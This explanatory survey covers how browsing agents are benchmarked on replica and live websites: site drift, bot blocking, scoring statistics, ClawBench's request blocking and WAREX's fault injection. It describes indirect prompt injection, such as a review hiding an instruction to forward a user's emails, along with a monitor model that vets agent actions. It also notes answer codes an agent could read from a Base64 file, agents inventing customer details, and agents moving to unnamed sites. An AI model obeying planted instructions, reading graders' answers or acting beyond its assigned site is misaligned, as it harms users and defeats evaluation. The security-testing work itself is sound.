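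Coding agents miss faults that people notice quickly. In a pilot of 26 sites, 13 had visual or asset defects, such as images that didn't match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow interactions, such as buttons that did nothing.

The team therefore added human reviewers, who compare each copy with the original, carry out every task and send the coding agent a list of repairs. An average site went through two or three rounds of one to two hours each, or roughly 300 to 900 hours of review for all 153 sites, in addition to construction time. The 57 volunteers finished the sites and their 3,518 tasks in about five months. By comparison, TheAgentCompany, a simulated company built by hand, took about 3,000 person-hours for 175 tasks. *WebHarbor* gives no defect count for the finished sites to compare with the pilot's, so it is unknown how much the reviewers improved them.

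About 32% of the tasks require a login, and 36% change stored records. In one task, on a copy of the home-services site Thumbtack, the agent asks exterminators for quotes to deal with ants in a kitchen, hires the one with the most reviews, marks the job complete and leaves a five-star review. On the real site, that would waste several exterminators' time and publish a false review.

Login itself may add little difficulty. *WebHarbor* also reports that four small models each completed 4 to 11 fewer of 226 tasks, a drop of 1.8 to 4.9 percentage points, when testers switched off WebArena's automatic login and put the account details in the task. But the models only had to type a name and a password, which is easier than logging in to a site that texts a code to the customer's phone.

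### Routes that nobody built

WebHarbor's replicas average 37 pages each, chosen around the tasks, so they may not support a route the builders didn't expect. For example, the builders might expect an agent to find a restaurant through the search box, but a new agent might open the map instead. Both routes lead to the booking form on the real site, but on the replica the map may be a still picture, or its link may lead to a missing page. This problem is worse with recorded pages.

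Suppose an agent stays on routes the builders covered in a fraction q of its runs, succeeds in a fraction p of those runs, and always fails in the rest. Its measured success rate is then q × p. An agent that would succeed 80% of the time on the real site scores 72% if it leaves the covered routes in one run out of ten. Missing routes can also distort comparisons between agents. The coding agent extended the replica wherever its own attempts got stuck, so an agent that browses in a similar way will have a higher q and a higher score without being any better on the real site.

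WebHarbor's builders try to limit dead ends by requiring every visible filter, tab and form to do something, and by extending a site when new tasks expose a gap. But an agent that finds the right answer by an unexpected route may still fail, because some grading scripts check which pages it visited. The model judge can report a fault in the site only if the fault makes the task impossible, so it can't report a dead end when another route works. The builders also kept only the tasks on which the scripts and the judge agreed, which may have removed those with the most alternative solutions.

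A tester can measure part of the problem by searching the log of page visits for requests to missing pages. If one agent requests missing pages far more often than another, the gap between their scores partly reflects what the builders left out.

### Pop-ups, consent banners and delays

Many replicas are tidier than the web. In *WebForge*, Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) use a series of AI agents to make messier sites. The agents plan a task, build an invented website for it rather than copying a named one, add disturbances, and test whether the task can be solved in a browser. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 passed that test.

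One WebForge task is to book a wedding venue for 80 guests. The agent has to find a Saturday in May 2026 when the white roses are in bloom and a colour-coded calendar shows a cheaper price band. A cookie banner appears one second after the page loads. A pop-up offering a private tour covers the page after a random delay of 5 to 15 seconds, so it may interrupt the search in one run and the booking form in another. The random delay is realistic, but it makes runs less repeatable, and WebForge was designed partly for repeatability.

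The revision that added the pop-ups also moved the site's error messages onto the page from the browser's own alert boxes, which block many automated agents. This is fair to the agents, although they may still encounter alert boxes on live sites.

WebForge's wedding site issues a confirmation code even when the agent gets the date, guest count or catering wrong, just as a real site would confirm a booking for the wrong day. Each of these mistakes produces a different code, so the tester can tell which one the agent made. Because WebForge's sites have no server, the correct code is stored in a file that comes with the site. The file is encoded in Base64, which anyone can reverse without a key, although Yuan and colleagues describe it as encrypted. An agent that opened the file could therefore read the correct code.

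The site also lists five venues, but only the right one has a full page. The other four lead to a "Content Unavailable" notice. The customer names the venue in this task, so the notice doesn't reveal the answer, but it would in a task that required comparing venues. A model could also infer from the notice that the site is a test.

Yuan and colleagues offer little evidence that scores on WebForge's sites carry over to real ones. Gemini 3 Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on both WebForge and the Browser Use Benchmark, an independent set of 100 hard tasks. A GPT model came lower on both, but it was GPT-5.2 on one and GPT-5 on the other. That leaves only two models in common, which would appear in the same order half the time by chance.

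Yuan and colleagues found that removing screenshots cut scores by 16 to 17 points, and they compare this with results from VisualWebArena. But VisualWebArena consists of self-hosted sites, so the similarity is between two simulations. The researchers say a formal comparison with other benchmarks was beyond their scope.

Whether the pop-ups make the replicas more realistic is also untested. When Yuan and colleagues removed the step that adds them, they measured how many tasks passed the solvability check, not how realistic the sites were. A better experiment would run the same agents on the same replicas with and without pop-ups, then compare each set of failures with the agents' failures on live sites.

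### Linked sites for security tests

Some attacks on agents involve more than one website. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read. For example, a restaurant review might include an instruction to forward the customer's emails to a stranger. To test this attack, a tester needs a review site, a mailbox and a way to check whether the agent forwarded the emails.

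WebArena can't easily support direct exchanges of information between its sites. *MUZZLE* (2026), a study of prompt injection, describes WebArena's applications as isolated from one another. In one task, the agent looks up museums on Wikipedia, plans a route on a map and saves it in a code repository, carrying the information from site to site itself.

*From the Wild Web to the Zoo*, by Grinstead, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, describes Zoo, a test environment from Mozilla, UC Berkeley and an independent researcher. Zoo joins email, identity management, shopping, collaborative tools and web analytics in one network. Each application runs in its own container, which keeps it separate from other programs on the same machine, but the applications can exchange messages and share state. Testers can reset the stored data and read all of it, for example to check the outbox for forwarded emails.

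*From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) used Zoo's forum and webmail because outsiders can post to the forum and send messages to the webmail without anyone vetting the content. The experimenters added six sites of their own, four controlled by the attacker and two for delivering forged messages. The webmail had to send and receive mail for these tests, but it didn't have to look like Gmail.

Google has built a "mirror dimension" of thousands of simulated websites, which its Chrome security team described in November 2026. According to Webrazzi's *Google'dan yapay zeka ajanları için simüle edilmiş internet ortamı* (2026), it lets Google test Chrome's agents against indirect prompt injection without touching real sites. Google also uses it to train agents, as Монахова reports in *Google создала «копию интернета» для обучения ИИ-агентов*.

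A year earlier, Google had described a defence that such an environment could test, in which a second model approves or rejects each action the browsing agent proposes. Testing it requires ordinary tasks as well as attacks, because a model that rejected every action would block all attacks but also legitimate tasks such as booking a restaurant. Thousands of sites offer a wide variety of both, but the number of sites doesn't show how much an agent can do on each one. A single page with a hidden instruction is enough to test whether an agent starts to obey it, but testing whether the agent would go on to transfer money requires a bank site with working transfers.

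### Which tests need appearance and which need behaviour

WebHarbor replaces some interactive maps with still pictures. A screenshot of the page may look right, but an agent can't drag the map to find a nearby restaurant. Counting pages and images won't reveal this kind of fault.

*WebHarbor* compares its sites with those in CUA-Gym, another set of generated sites, by counting images and lines of code. WebHarbor averages 1,320 images per site, compared with 0.6 for CUA-Gym, but has only about 12% more code. The measured advantage is therefore mostly visual. Lines of code are a crude measure of how a site behaves. A tester could measure behaviour better by trying the same harmless actions on the copy and the original and counting how often the resulting pages match.

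How much each kind of match matters depends on the test:

| What the test measures | Appearance needed | Behaviour needed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the right control in a screenshot | Close match, including images and clutter | Little |
| Finding the right control in the page's HTML | The code must match; the look matters less | Little |
| Completing a booking or purchase | Enough for the agent to find its way | Close match on every plausible route, with changes that persist |
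| Recovering from errors | Error messages like those on the real site | Failures, delays and sold-out items that the tester can switch on |
| Resisting hidden instructions | Realistic places for outsiders to post content | Working links between sites, and effects that the tester can inspect |
| Willingness to cause harm | Enough for the agent to treat the site as real | The harmful action and its consequences |

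## Changing sites, blocked agents and repeatable results

Testers can start every run on a replica from the same saved state, but they can't reset a live website. If an agent books a table on Monday and fails the same task on Tuesday, the cause may be the agent, a change to the site, or a bot check the agent happened to trigger.

How much site changes matter depends on the tester's aim. Repeating a run means giving the same agent the same task again to see how much its results vary. Reproducing a published score means following another team's procedure, usually months later, and getting about the same number. Comparing two agents means estimating the gap between them, which doesn't require a stable website. If a new calendar makes the booking harder, testers can run both agents on it on the same day. Reproducing an old score is more difficult because the old calendar is gone.

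### What changes between runs

| What varies on a live site | Effect on the restaurant task | What the tester can control |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Someone else takes the last table on Friday | The time of the run |
| Layout | The "Confirm" button moves into a new menu | The time of the run |
| The site's own A/B tests | Two visitors see different calendars in the same minute | Very little, though a recording shows which one appeared |
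| Region | A visitor in Germany has to dismiss a cookie banner | The location of the browser |
| Account state | A returning customer's phone number is already filled in | A fresh or identical account for each run |
| Bot defences | A CAPTCHA appears on the third visit | The type of browser and the pace of the visits |

Drift is change in a live site that alters a task's difficulty, its answer or whether anyone can complete it. Testers soon notice an impossible task because every agent fails it. They can more easily miss a task that has become harder, and may blame the agent for the lower score.

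Language models usually choose their words partly by chance, so an agent may behave differently even on two identical pages. A tester can separate this randomness from changes in the site by starting ten copies of the agent at once and ten more a week later. Differences within a batch come mostly from the model and any A/B tests on the site. If the model and harness stay the same but nine copies pass in the first week and two in the second, the site or its defences have probably changed.

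Sites change little from one day to the next. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues checked 330 online stores for facts such as price, tax and return terms on 7 October 2026 and again the next day. Only 1.5% of 21,120 checks gave a different result, and access to the product page changed at 13 stores. The checks could have missed changes in layout. Changes add up over longer periods, and *WebHarbor* found that 22% of WebVoyager tasks had gone out of date over two years.

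### Expired and blocked tasks

That 22% is about 141 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks. *WebHarbor* attributes them to website changes without giving a breakdown. Other tasks expire on a known date. Akkil and colleagues counted more than 75 WebVoyager tasks with fixed dates, such as finding a hotel in Bali for 1 to 4 January 2024.

If 22% of the tasks have expired and a tester counts them as failures, an agent that completes all the others scores 78%. The missing 22 points don't measure the agent's ability, so the tester should drop or rewrite the expired tasks. The tester should identify these tasks before anyone looks at the results, because afterwards it becomes tempting to call a task expired when a favoured agent failed it.

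Blocked tasks are a harder problem because users still want them done. In *WebHarbor*'s experiments, bot detection blocked about 114 of the 300 tasks in Online-Mind2Web (38%). A tester using a different browser or IP address could get a different figure.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of the tasks it can reach. Write b for the blocked share and p for the success rate on the rest. If every blocked task counts as a failure, the score is

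(1 − b) × p = 0.62 × 0.60 = 37.2%

If the agent would have completed every blocked task, its score on the full set would be

(1 − b) × p + b = 0.372 + 0.38 = 75.2%

The agent's score on the full set could lie anywhere between these figures. The range is 38 points wide because 38% of the results are missing, and repeating the reachable tasks won't narrow it.

Many testers drop the blocked tasks and report the pass rate on the rest. That rate is correct for the full set only if the agent would have passed the blocked tasks at the same rate. Dropping them overstates the score by b × (p − r), where b is the share of tasks blocked, p is the pass rate on the rest, and r is the rate at which the agent would have passed the blocked tasks. If b is 38%, p is 60% and r is 30%, the true score is 48.6% and the overstatement is 11.4 points.

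There are reasons to expect r to be lower than p. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues sent two automated visitors, which openly identified themselves, to 555 merchants' sites. Neither visitor could read the home page at 8% of sports and venue sites, 29% of retail sites and 43% of travel sites, though the sample included only 35 travel sites. Travel sites also tend to have awkward calendars, and OpenAI's Operator had its lowest success rate on Booking.com. Dropping blocked tasks may therefore remove many of the hard ones.

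Long tasks also give a site more chances to block the agent. If each page carries a 1% chance of a block, blocks stop about 5% of five-page runs and 33% of forty-page runs. The remaining tasks are then shorter on average than the ones users ask for. They could still be harder if the blocked sites happened to be easy, but a tester can't tell from the remaining tasks alone.

Agents are even harder to compare when they lose different tasks. In one analysis of three small agents, *WebHarbor* had valid results for all three on only 139 Online-Mind2Web tasks. If all three had lost the same 38% of tasks, 186 would have remained, compared with about 71 if each had lost 38% independently. The actual number falls between these, which suggests that some sites block nearly every run and others only some. This inference is rough because the 38% may not apply to each agent and other faults can also invalidate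 a run.

In 128 of the 139 remaining tasks, the agent had to find information. Most Online-Mind2Web tasks are of this kind, but a comparison limited to those 139 provides almost no evidence about bookings or purchases.

A tester can avoid most of the confusion by publishing the blocked share, the success rate on reachable tasks and the range for the full set. The 37.2% is more useful to a customer who will run the agent in the same browser set-up, because a block stops the customer's booking too. The 60% is a better starting point for a researcher who wants to know how well the model uses websites, as long as the researcher takes into account which sites it leaves out.

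### Whether a block is the agent's failure

Most benchmarks give different agents the same tasks, but de Valois-Franklin and colleagues varied the shop while keeping the task and the method of visiting fixed. They studied an airline, a resort, a hotel and a subscription service that ships hardware, with one purchase request for each. Each request set a budget and a refund or cancellation condition.

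They used three kinds of visitor: a simple program that downloaded pages, an automated browser, and an ordinary browser operated by an AI assistant while a person approved each step. The first two identified themselves as bots. Three of the four merchants blocked both from the pages with the offer, but the ordinary browser could read all three sites.

The refused visitors never reached the offer, so their skill at using a website played no part in the refusals. But the experiment doesn't show that the merchants object to agents that identify themselves, because the ordinary browser differed from the other two in several ways and the researchers sent no automated visitor that concealed what it was. The sites might have refused any automated program, or any visitor from that network in Ontario.

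Of the 555 sites in the larger survey, 25 served their home page to the simple program but challenged or refused the automated browser, while 10 did the opposite. Two harnesses running the same model could therefore be blocked on different sites. A block depends on both the site and the browser set-up, so a score that counts it as the model's failure is misleading.

For the shops, de Valois-Franklin and colleagues count a block as a failure of access and mark everything behind it as unknown. Two of their assessments scored 50 out of 100 on the evidence collected, but one had 15% of the planned evidence and the other had 90%. With the unknowns included, the first score could lie anywhere from 7.5 to 92.5, and the second from 45 to 55. An agent tester could likewise record that the agent failed to reach the restaurant's site and that its ability to book there is unknown.

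Counting every block as an ordinary failure would also reward developers for disguising their agents as people. Reporting blocks separately reduces that incentive. Akkil and colleagues consider it unrealistic and ethically problematic to expect agents to get past CAPTCHAs on their own.

Even when an agent gets in, the site may not give it enough information to decide. The ordinary browser couldn't confirm that any of the three offers it examined met the buyer's conditions. The hotel, for example, listed a mandatory nightly fee for the site's default dates but not for the dates requested. In the assessment of 330 stores, the simple program could establish the full price at only 18. Missing tax was the most common reason it failed. The count of 18 is probably too low, because when an AI model audited 192 of the automatic verdicts on prices and terms, its judgments matched only 62% of them,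 and most of the errors failed stores for omitting terms that their pages did state.

Still, an agent that stops and reports that it can't confirm the total may be doing what a customer with a fixed budget wants, so a benchmark should have a way to mark that as correct.

### How WebVoyager scores became hard to compare

Many teams separately maintain the same live benchmark, WebVoyager. Akkil and colleagues had two annotators review all 643 tasks and compared how earlier evaluations had used them. They found 11 problems, some in the wording of the tasks and others in the testing procedure.

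The choice of tasks alone can change how agents rank. Browser Use, an open-source agent, scored 89% after its developers removed 55 tasks they considered impossible, though Akkil and colleagues say many were merely difficult. Another agent, Skyvern 2.0, scored 85.8% after its developers removed 8 tasks. If all the removed tasks count as failures, Browser Use falls to 81.4% and Skyvern to 84.7%, which reverses their order. Some of the tasks may have been impossible, so the published order could still be right.

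Other choices raised scores in ways that readers of the results wouldn't see. Skyvern's developers changed a search for a five-star cookie recipe to one with at least 4.5 stars, which is easier to find. Browser Use's developers rechecked runs that an automatic judge had marked as failed or unclear, but not those it had marked as successful, so the review could only raise the score. Of the 11 published results that Akkil and colleagues compared, only three included the agent's location, and only three included an explanation of how the testers had handled CAPTCHAs.

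Their own version, Emergence WebVoyager, replaces these choices with rules. A script fills in the dates, so a hotel search might always be for a stay starting 20 days after the test. A request for locksmiths "open now" becomes one for locksmiths open at 10 a.m. The guidelines recommend using a US IP address. A person may solve a CAPTCHA on a site that the task requires. The tester may repeat a run after an outage or a block, but not after the agent itself makes an error or crashes. Two researchers judge each run against written criteria.

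The judges agreed on 95.9% of the results, which Akkil and colleagues say is substantially higher than on earlier live benchmarks. Standardising the procedure therefore seems to have made the judging more consistent. Akkil and colleagues report only one test of Operator, so it is unknown whether standardising also made the scores more repeatable.

It is also unknown how much of Operator's drop from 87% to 68.6% came from the new procedure, because the tasks changed too. Running Operator once under each procedure on the tasks that stayed the same would have helped separate the two effects. The CAPTCHA rule also makes the score too high for an agent that will work unattended.

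### Measuring the effect of a redesign

When a live site is redesigned, its content and defences often change too. In *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) isolated the redesign by building six versions each of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop. The versions imitate web design from different eras but keep the same articles, products and tasks. An old version may have its search box at the bottom of the page, while a modern one may have a pop-up advertisement and icons instead of labelled buttons.

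People completed 97.1% of the test tasks on every version. The agents' scores varied much more. When given screenshots with the possible targets marked, Qwen-3 VL 8B, a small open model, scored between 2.6% and 21.4%, depending on the version. When it read the page's HTML instead, it scored only between 20.4% and 27.8%. The pages' appearance had changed more than their underlying code, which probably explains the difference.

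A redesign can also change which agent scores higher. With marked screenshots, Google's Gemma-3 12B beat Qwen-3 VL 8B on the three oldest designs and lost to it on the other three. Gemma led 9.1% to 4.5% on the second version, and Qwen led 21.4% to 14.8% on the fourth. The test set has only about 100 tasks, so each gap is uncertain, but the pattern across all six versions is stronger evidence that the ranking changed. Testers therefore can't correct an old leaderboard by subtracting the same number of points from every agent.

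Training on one design made the problem worse. Ishmam and Marino trained a small text model, Qwen-3 4B, on only the oldest version. It then scored 23.0% on that version and 9.7% on the fifth, where the untrained model had scored 18.8%. After training on the first five versions, it scored 29.7% on the sixth, up from 23.0% without training. Training on varied designs seems to protect an agent against redesigns, at least in part.

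These results show that a redesign alone can greatly change an agent's performance, but not how large the effect is on today's web. The versions span decades of web design, while a real site might only move a menu or replace a calendar. The models were also small and all averaged below 40% across the versions, so most redesigns might have little effect on a much stronger agent.

### Refreshing the tasks

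The obvious remedy for expired tasks is to update them. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) updated the time-sensitive tasks in each live benchmark they used in *Fara-1.5*, a report on a family of browser agents from Microsoft. They updated 270 tasks in their own benchmark, WebTailBench, and also changed its scoring. The old scoring favoured agents that made up a customer's missing details, but an agent that stops because it lacks those details can now pass.

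The new scoring is better, but its scores can't be compared directly with those from the old version. Awadallah and colleagues allowed a fair comparison of their own models by also testing the older Fara-7B on the new version. It completed 24.1% of the tasks, compared with 32.3% for the newer Fara1.5-9B.

Their comparisons with other companies' agents are weaker. They say Fara1.5-27B outperforms Operator on WebVoyager, 89.3% to 87.0%. The Fara score comes from refreshed tasks in 2026. OpenAI reported the Operator score about a year earlier, after removing an unknown number of tasks. Given those differences, a lead of 2.3 points is too small to show that Fara1.5-27B is better.

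Akkil and colleagues suggest that when a task becomes impossible, the benchmark's maintainers should remove it and recalculate all earlier scores without it. This keeps old and new scores comparable if the developers have published a result for every task. It doesn't work for replacement tasks, because the older agents never attempted them. Repeated removals would also leave a benchmark made up of tasks that rely on the parts of the web that change least.

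Another approach is to test each task soon after writing it. In *CAP*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 420 tasks that span several websites and evaluated each one within about a week of annotating it. They avoided information that changes quickly and advise testers to publish the date of each evaluation, but they still expect scores to drift.

Xu and colleagues also started with 139 websites and removed the ones that block automation or require a login, which left 108. They did this so that a blocked agent wouldn't be mistaken for an incapable one. This limits a CAP score to sites that admit agents without an account, but a shopper can't choose shops on that basis.

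Awadallah and colleagues tried to reduce blocking instead of avoiding the sites that block agents. They ran the agent through a commercial service that hosts browsers, then repeated the blocked tasks without the service. This recovers some missing results, but it also gives blocked tasks a second attempt that tasks that failed for other reasons don't get. An agent that was already making mistakes when it was blocked can start over.

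### Repeated runs and confidence intervals

Repeating each task reduces the effect of the model's randomness. Awadallah and colleagues ran their models three times and reported 95% confidence intervals, such as 63.4% ± 4.3 for Fara1.5-9B on the 300 tasks of Online-Mind2Web.

Three runs of the same 300 tasks provide less information than one run of 900 different tasks. The margin of error would be about ±5.5 points if the agent always got the same result on a given task, because the repeats would add nothing, and about ±3.1 if all 900 results were independent. The published margin falls between the two, as expected for an agent that is consistent on some tasks and erratic on others.

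A confidence interval of this kind doesn't account for conditions that all the runs share. Three runs from one data centre in the same week share its region, its reputation with bot defences and that week's website designs. A later team could follow the procedure exactly and still get a score outside the interval. Spreading the runs over several weeks and locations would give a wider, more realistic interval, but it would cost more.

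### Running two agents side by side

For a comparison, the best protection against drift is to run both agents on each task at about the same time, from the same region and with the same browser set-up. The tester then looks at the tasks on which their results differ. If n is the number of tasks, A the number that only the first agent passed and B the number that only the second passed, the gap is (A − B)/n and its standard error is about

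√(A + B − (A − B)²/n) / n

Suppose the first agent passes 180 of 300 tasks and the second passes 162, a gap of 6 points. If the tester ignores the pairing, the standard error of the gap is about 4.0 points, so the lead could easily be luck. Now suppose the first agent passed 36 tasks that the second failed, and the second passed 18 that the first failed. With pairing, the standard error is about 2.4 points, and the same lead is fairly convincing. Pairing helps because tasks that are easy or hard for both agents no longer add noise.

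Two agents' runs on a replica can be months apart because the site stays fixed, but on a live site they need to be close together. Even then, the first agent's visit may trigger a limit that affects the second, so the tester should vary the order and use separate sessions. The site's A/B tests may also show the agents different pages. Random order and many tasks turn this into noise but don't remove it.

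Blocks also remain a problem because a site may admit one agent and block the other. The tester then has to drop the pair or count the block as a failure, and dropping pairs can leave as few tasks as the 139 in *WebHarbor*'s analysis. A paired test also needs both agents to be available. Once a company has withdrawn or updated an older agent, only its published score is left. Even a fair ranking from May might not hold after the sites change, as the reversal between Gemma and Qwen suggests.

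### Keeping a record of each run

A good recording lets other people check a result after the site has changed. Akkil and colleagues ask for a video or a full set of screenshots. Xu and colleagues publish the date they annotated each task, and also provide archived addresses for some of the pages. The recorded traces in ClawBench serve a similar purpose.

With such a record, a second judge can regrade an old run and see whether the agent chose the wrong date, met a CAPTCHA or arrived after the last table was booked. This lets others check the published score and correct it if the first judge was wrong. The record can't be used to score a new agent, which might open a page that the old agent never visited.

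## Blocking and altering the traffic between agent and site

Interception means reading, blocking or altering the network traffic between an agent and a site during a test. A tester can use it to stop a booking, or to show the agent a higher price and see how it reacts. A recording only lets the tester study the booking afterwards.

In the restaurant task, reading the traffic gives the tester a good record, but the agent still makes a real reservation. Blocking stops a request before it reaches the site. If s is the site's state and a is pressing "Confirm", the site stays in s instead of moving to T(s, a), the state that pressing the button would have produced. Altering changes the site's response on its way to the agent, so other diners still see the ordinary page. The site sends an observation o, and the agent receives I(o), where I is a function the tester has written, such as one that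 raises every price by 10%.

### In the page, in the browser or in a proxy

A script inside the page can record clicks and keystrokes or change the text. A harness can get a similar effect by editing the copy of the page that it passes to the model. Editing the copy is simple, but a pop-up that exists only there can't respond to a click. *WAREX* criticises an early study of pop-ups that used this method, because the study could measure whether an agent clicked but not what it did next.

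The browser gives the tester more control. Chrome has an interface for developers, the Chrome DevTools Protocol, that can pause each request before it leaves the machine, so the tester can read the address and contents and then release or cancel the request. But this works only for Chrome's own traffic. An agent that can also run command-line programs could send a booking request without using the browser.

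A proxy is a separate program that relays traffic between the browser and the site. Websites normally encrypt their traffic, so the tester has to install a certificate that makes the test machine trust the proxy. The browser then opens an encrypted connection to the proxy, which decrypts each request, reads or changes it, and sends it to the site over a second encrypted connection. Replies come back the same way. The proxy can decrypt traffic only from machines that trust the certificate, so the tester can't read other users' traffic.

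A proxy can intercept traffic from every program on the machine, but some programs accept only a specific certificate and refuse to connect through the proxy. The site also receives the proxy's connection instead of the browser's, and some bot defences may detect the difference. This matters more on a live site than on a replica without them.

### One booking in ClawBench

ClawBench, which Zhang and colleagues released in April 2026, blocks requests in the browser. It has 153 tasks on 144 live platforms. The researchers asked participants which websites they used regularly and what they did there, then turned the answers into instructions. The sites in a 20-task selection include OpenTable, which takes restaurant bookings.

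For the restaurant task, a person first makes the booking in the recorded browser that the agent will use. Pressing "Confirm" produces a request containing the date, time, party size and name. An annotator marks it as the final request and writes a rule specifying its address, type and required fields.

The agent then starts in a fresh browser with no cookies. It has a file of details about an invented customer, Alex Green, and a new email address for signing up to sites. All its traffic goes through normally until a request matches the rule. The harness saves that request, cancels it and stops the agent. A run also ends after 30 minutes or after 5 minutes without an action.

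A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then judges the run by comparing the captured request and the recording with the human's booking. The agent may take different steps, but the details in its request have to match.

Judging an agent against a single human run can mark a correct choice as an error. One task was to order a Big Mac and a 20-piece box of McNuggets from DoorDash. The judge faulted Sonnet for choosing the 20-piece box because the person had bought two boxes of ten. Sonnet deserved to fail because it never finished the checkout, but Zhang and colleagues also list the run as an example of choosing the wrong product.

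### Scores, and how far to trust the judge

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models with one harness, OpenClaw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 33.3% of the tasks, followed by Qwen 3.5 with 26.1% and GLM-5 with 24.2%. GPT-5.4 passed 6.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite came last with 3.3%. There were 68 tasks that no model solved, and none that all eight solved.

The judge agreed with human reviewers on 93.5% of Sonnet's runs and 85.0% of GPT-5.4's. The second figure is much worse than it sounds. If the judge passes A of n runs, people pass H, and both pass the same C runs, then

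agreement = (n − A − H + 2C) / n

For GPT-5.4, the judge marked 10 of 153 runs as successes and the reviewers marked 13. Their 85.0% agreement means that they had no successes in common, unless they graded different runs. A judge that marked every run as a failure would have agreed with the reviewers 91.5% of the time.

The same calculation for Sonnet gives 47 shared successes, out of 51 passed by the judge and 53 by people. Sonnet's score is therefore fairly trustworthy, even though the judge was a copy of the same model. GPT-5.4's total is close to the human total only because the judge's wrong passes and wrong failures nearly cancelled out.

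### Why the agents failed

Zhang and colleagues read 26 of Sonnet's failed runs and attributed some of them to more than one cause. Bot defences stopped eight, and seven ended just before the final submission. Five got stuck at login or sign-up, four involved the wrong version of a product, three went into long loops and two contained invented details. One agent invented a phone number for a donation to Make-A-Wish and still passed.

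Sonnet made a median of 120 browser calls in failed runs and 64 in successful ones. A site could also easily tell the agents from people, because the agents typed with gaps of 3 to 16 milliseconds between keys, compared with 191 to 271 for people, and didn't move a mouse pointer across the page.

GPT-5.4, by contrast, sent no web requests in at least half of its runs, and it ended 85 of the 153 runs itself. A run in which the model never opens the restaurant's page is little evidence of whether it can use a calendar, so the 6.5% may reflect how the model responded to this harness and its instructions more than that ability.

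Later scores support that reading. In documentation from mid-2026, Zhang and colleagues list results on the same 153 tasks with another harness, Hermes. GPT-5.4 rose to 25.5% and Sonnet 4.6 to 56.9%. Claude Opus 4.6, which was not among the original eight models, reached 61.4%. The websites may have changed between the two sets of runs, but the increases are large for unchanged models.

A second version of the benchmark has 130 tasks on 63 platforms. A script checks whether the agent sent the right kind of final request, and a language model judge then checks the contents. Claude Opus 4.7 sent the right kind of request in 71 tasks. The judge passed 58 of them (44.6% of all tasks) under a lenient rule, which accepts a request unless it contradicts the instruction, and 32 (24.6%) under a strict rule, which rejects anything ambiguous.

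When a site splits a booking across several requests, the last one is likely to be ambiguous. It may contain only a reservation code, with the party size in an earlier request. A judge that looks only at the last request then can't tell whether the table is for two or four.

Opus 4.7 led the second version in the mid-2026 results, ahead of GPT-5.5. Developers have released stronger models since then, so the best agents would probably score higher now.

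### How well the block protects the site

Blocking a booking request protects the restaurant only if the rule matches the right request and no earlier step does harm. Zhang and colleagues therefore excluded tasks with more than one irreversible step, uncontrolled changes to account settings, or real payments or subscriptions that they couldn't block safely. They also excluded read-only tasks, sites that require a phone code or government ID, and sites that were unavailable or restricted by region. These exclusions make the test safer but leave out many restaurants, such as those that take a deposit and then ask for a code sent by text message.

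In the human reference runs, the harness blocked every marked final request that the person reached and didn't block any ordinary navigation. This is a good check that the software works, but the annotators wrote the rules from the human's route, so it is weaker evidence that the harness would block the right requests when an agent takes a different route.

The agents triggered the block much less often, in 111 of their 1,224 runs and on 35 different tasks. The judge passed about 215 runs, including at least one on each of 85 tasks. At least 104 successful runs therefore ended without a block, and at least 50 of the solved tasks never triggered one.

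Part of the explanation is that the judge can pass an agent that stops at a phone check or tries to pay with the fake card it was given. The later documentation also says that tasks behind a payment wall, such as ordering Pad Thai on Uber Eats, use a rule that no request can match. Zhang and colleagues write that the harness catches the order before it reaches the company, but it can't do so with that rule. The lack of a valid card prevents the delivery instead, which would not protect a restaurant that takes bookings without a card.

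Agents also leave the site the rule was written for. GLM-5 couldn't get past Zillow's bot check, so it moved to another rental site, viewit.ca, but submitted nothing there. In another run, the agent replaced a rental application on Zillow with a contact message on viewit.ca. A rule for Zillow wouldn't stop that message from reaching a landlord. Agents also switched from Uber Eats to other delivery services. A stricter harness could block every write action outside the named site, but that could break logins and payment forms that rely on other companies' servers.

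ClawBench disables command-line tools that could send requests without going through the browser. But the steps before the final request still reach the site's server. In a successful run on the scheduling site Doodle, for example, the agent created an account before the harness blocked the meeting poll.

To look for side effects, Zhang and colleagues examined 177,687 other requests of the types that can change data on a server. About 99% were for tracking, advertising, security checks or reading data. Another 0.7% were for logins, and 464 requests contained words such as "submit", "checkout" or "payment". The researchers inspected these and found none that completed an irreversible action. However, a search for such words can miss a booking request whose address contains none of them.

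A rule can also match too early. On the cosmetics site Soko Glam, the page sent a preliminary checkout request while Sonnet was still typing the delivery address. The request matched the rule even though the street, city and phone number were blank. The recording ends in the middle of the address, and the researchers say the agent failed to commit. But the harness is designed to stop the agent as soon as a request matches, so it may have ended the run.

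Because the server never replies to the final request, the test also can't show how the agent would handle a problem at that point. The restaurant might have offered 7:30 instead, which a good agent would have handled. If the reply had been slow, a careless agent might have pressed "Confirm" again and reserved two tables.

### Adding faults to existing tests

*WAREX* uses a proxy to test how agents cope when a website malfunctions. The tester chooses a fault and when it should appear, for instance on the first visit to a page or on every third visit. Neither the site's server nor the agent's code changes.

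*WAREX* applied faults to three benchmarks with GPT-4o as the model. REAL and WebArena (660 of its tasks) use replicas, while WebVoyager uses live websites. To simulate a network error, the proxy waited ten seconds and showed an error page. To simulate a server error, it returned the standard code for an internal failure. *WAREX* then repeated both tests with an added instruction to refresh the page after a temporary error.

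| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | Network error, told to refresh | Server error | Server error, told to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (replica) | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL (replica) | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager (live) | 42.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% | 30.0% | 41.0% |

On WebVoyager, adding one instruction restored nearly all the lost performance, so the agent had been able to recover but hadn't tried. The server-error result is less certain, because the gain from the instruction is 0.25% in the paper's text but 11 points in its table. Each benchmark had its own agent, so the difference between WebVoyager and the replicas may have nothing to do with live sites. WebVoyager's agent, for example, went to Google when it encountered an error, which helped when one site failed but not when the whole connection seemed to be down.

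The same fault can also do more damage on one site than another. *WAREX* delayed some of the scripts that make buttons and menus work. This had almost no effect on WebVoyager, because live pages load many scripts and the proxy delayed only five per task. The replicas load fewer scripts, so each delay did more damage. A tester comparing live sites with replicas has to match how much of the page breaks as well as the length of the delay.

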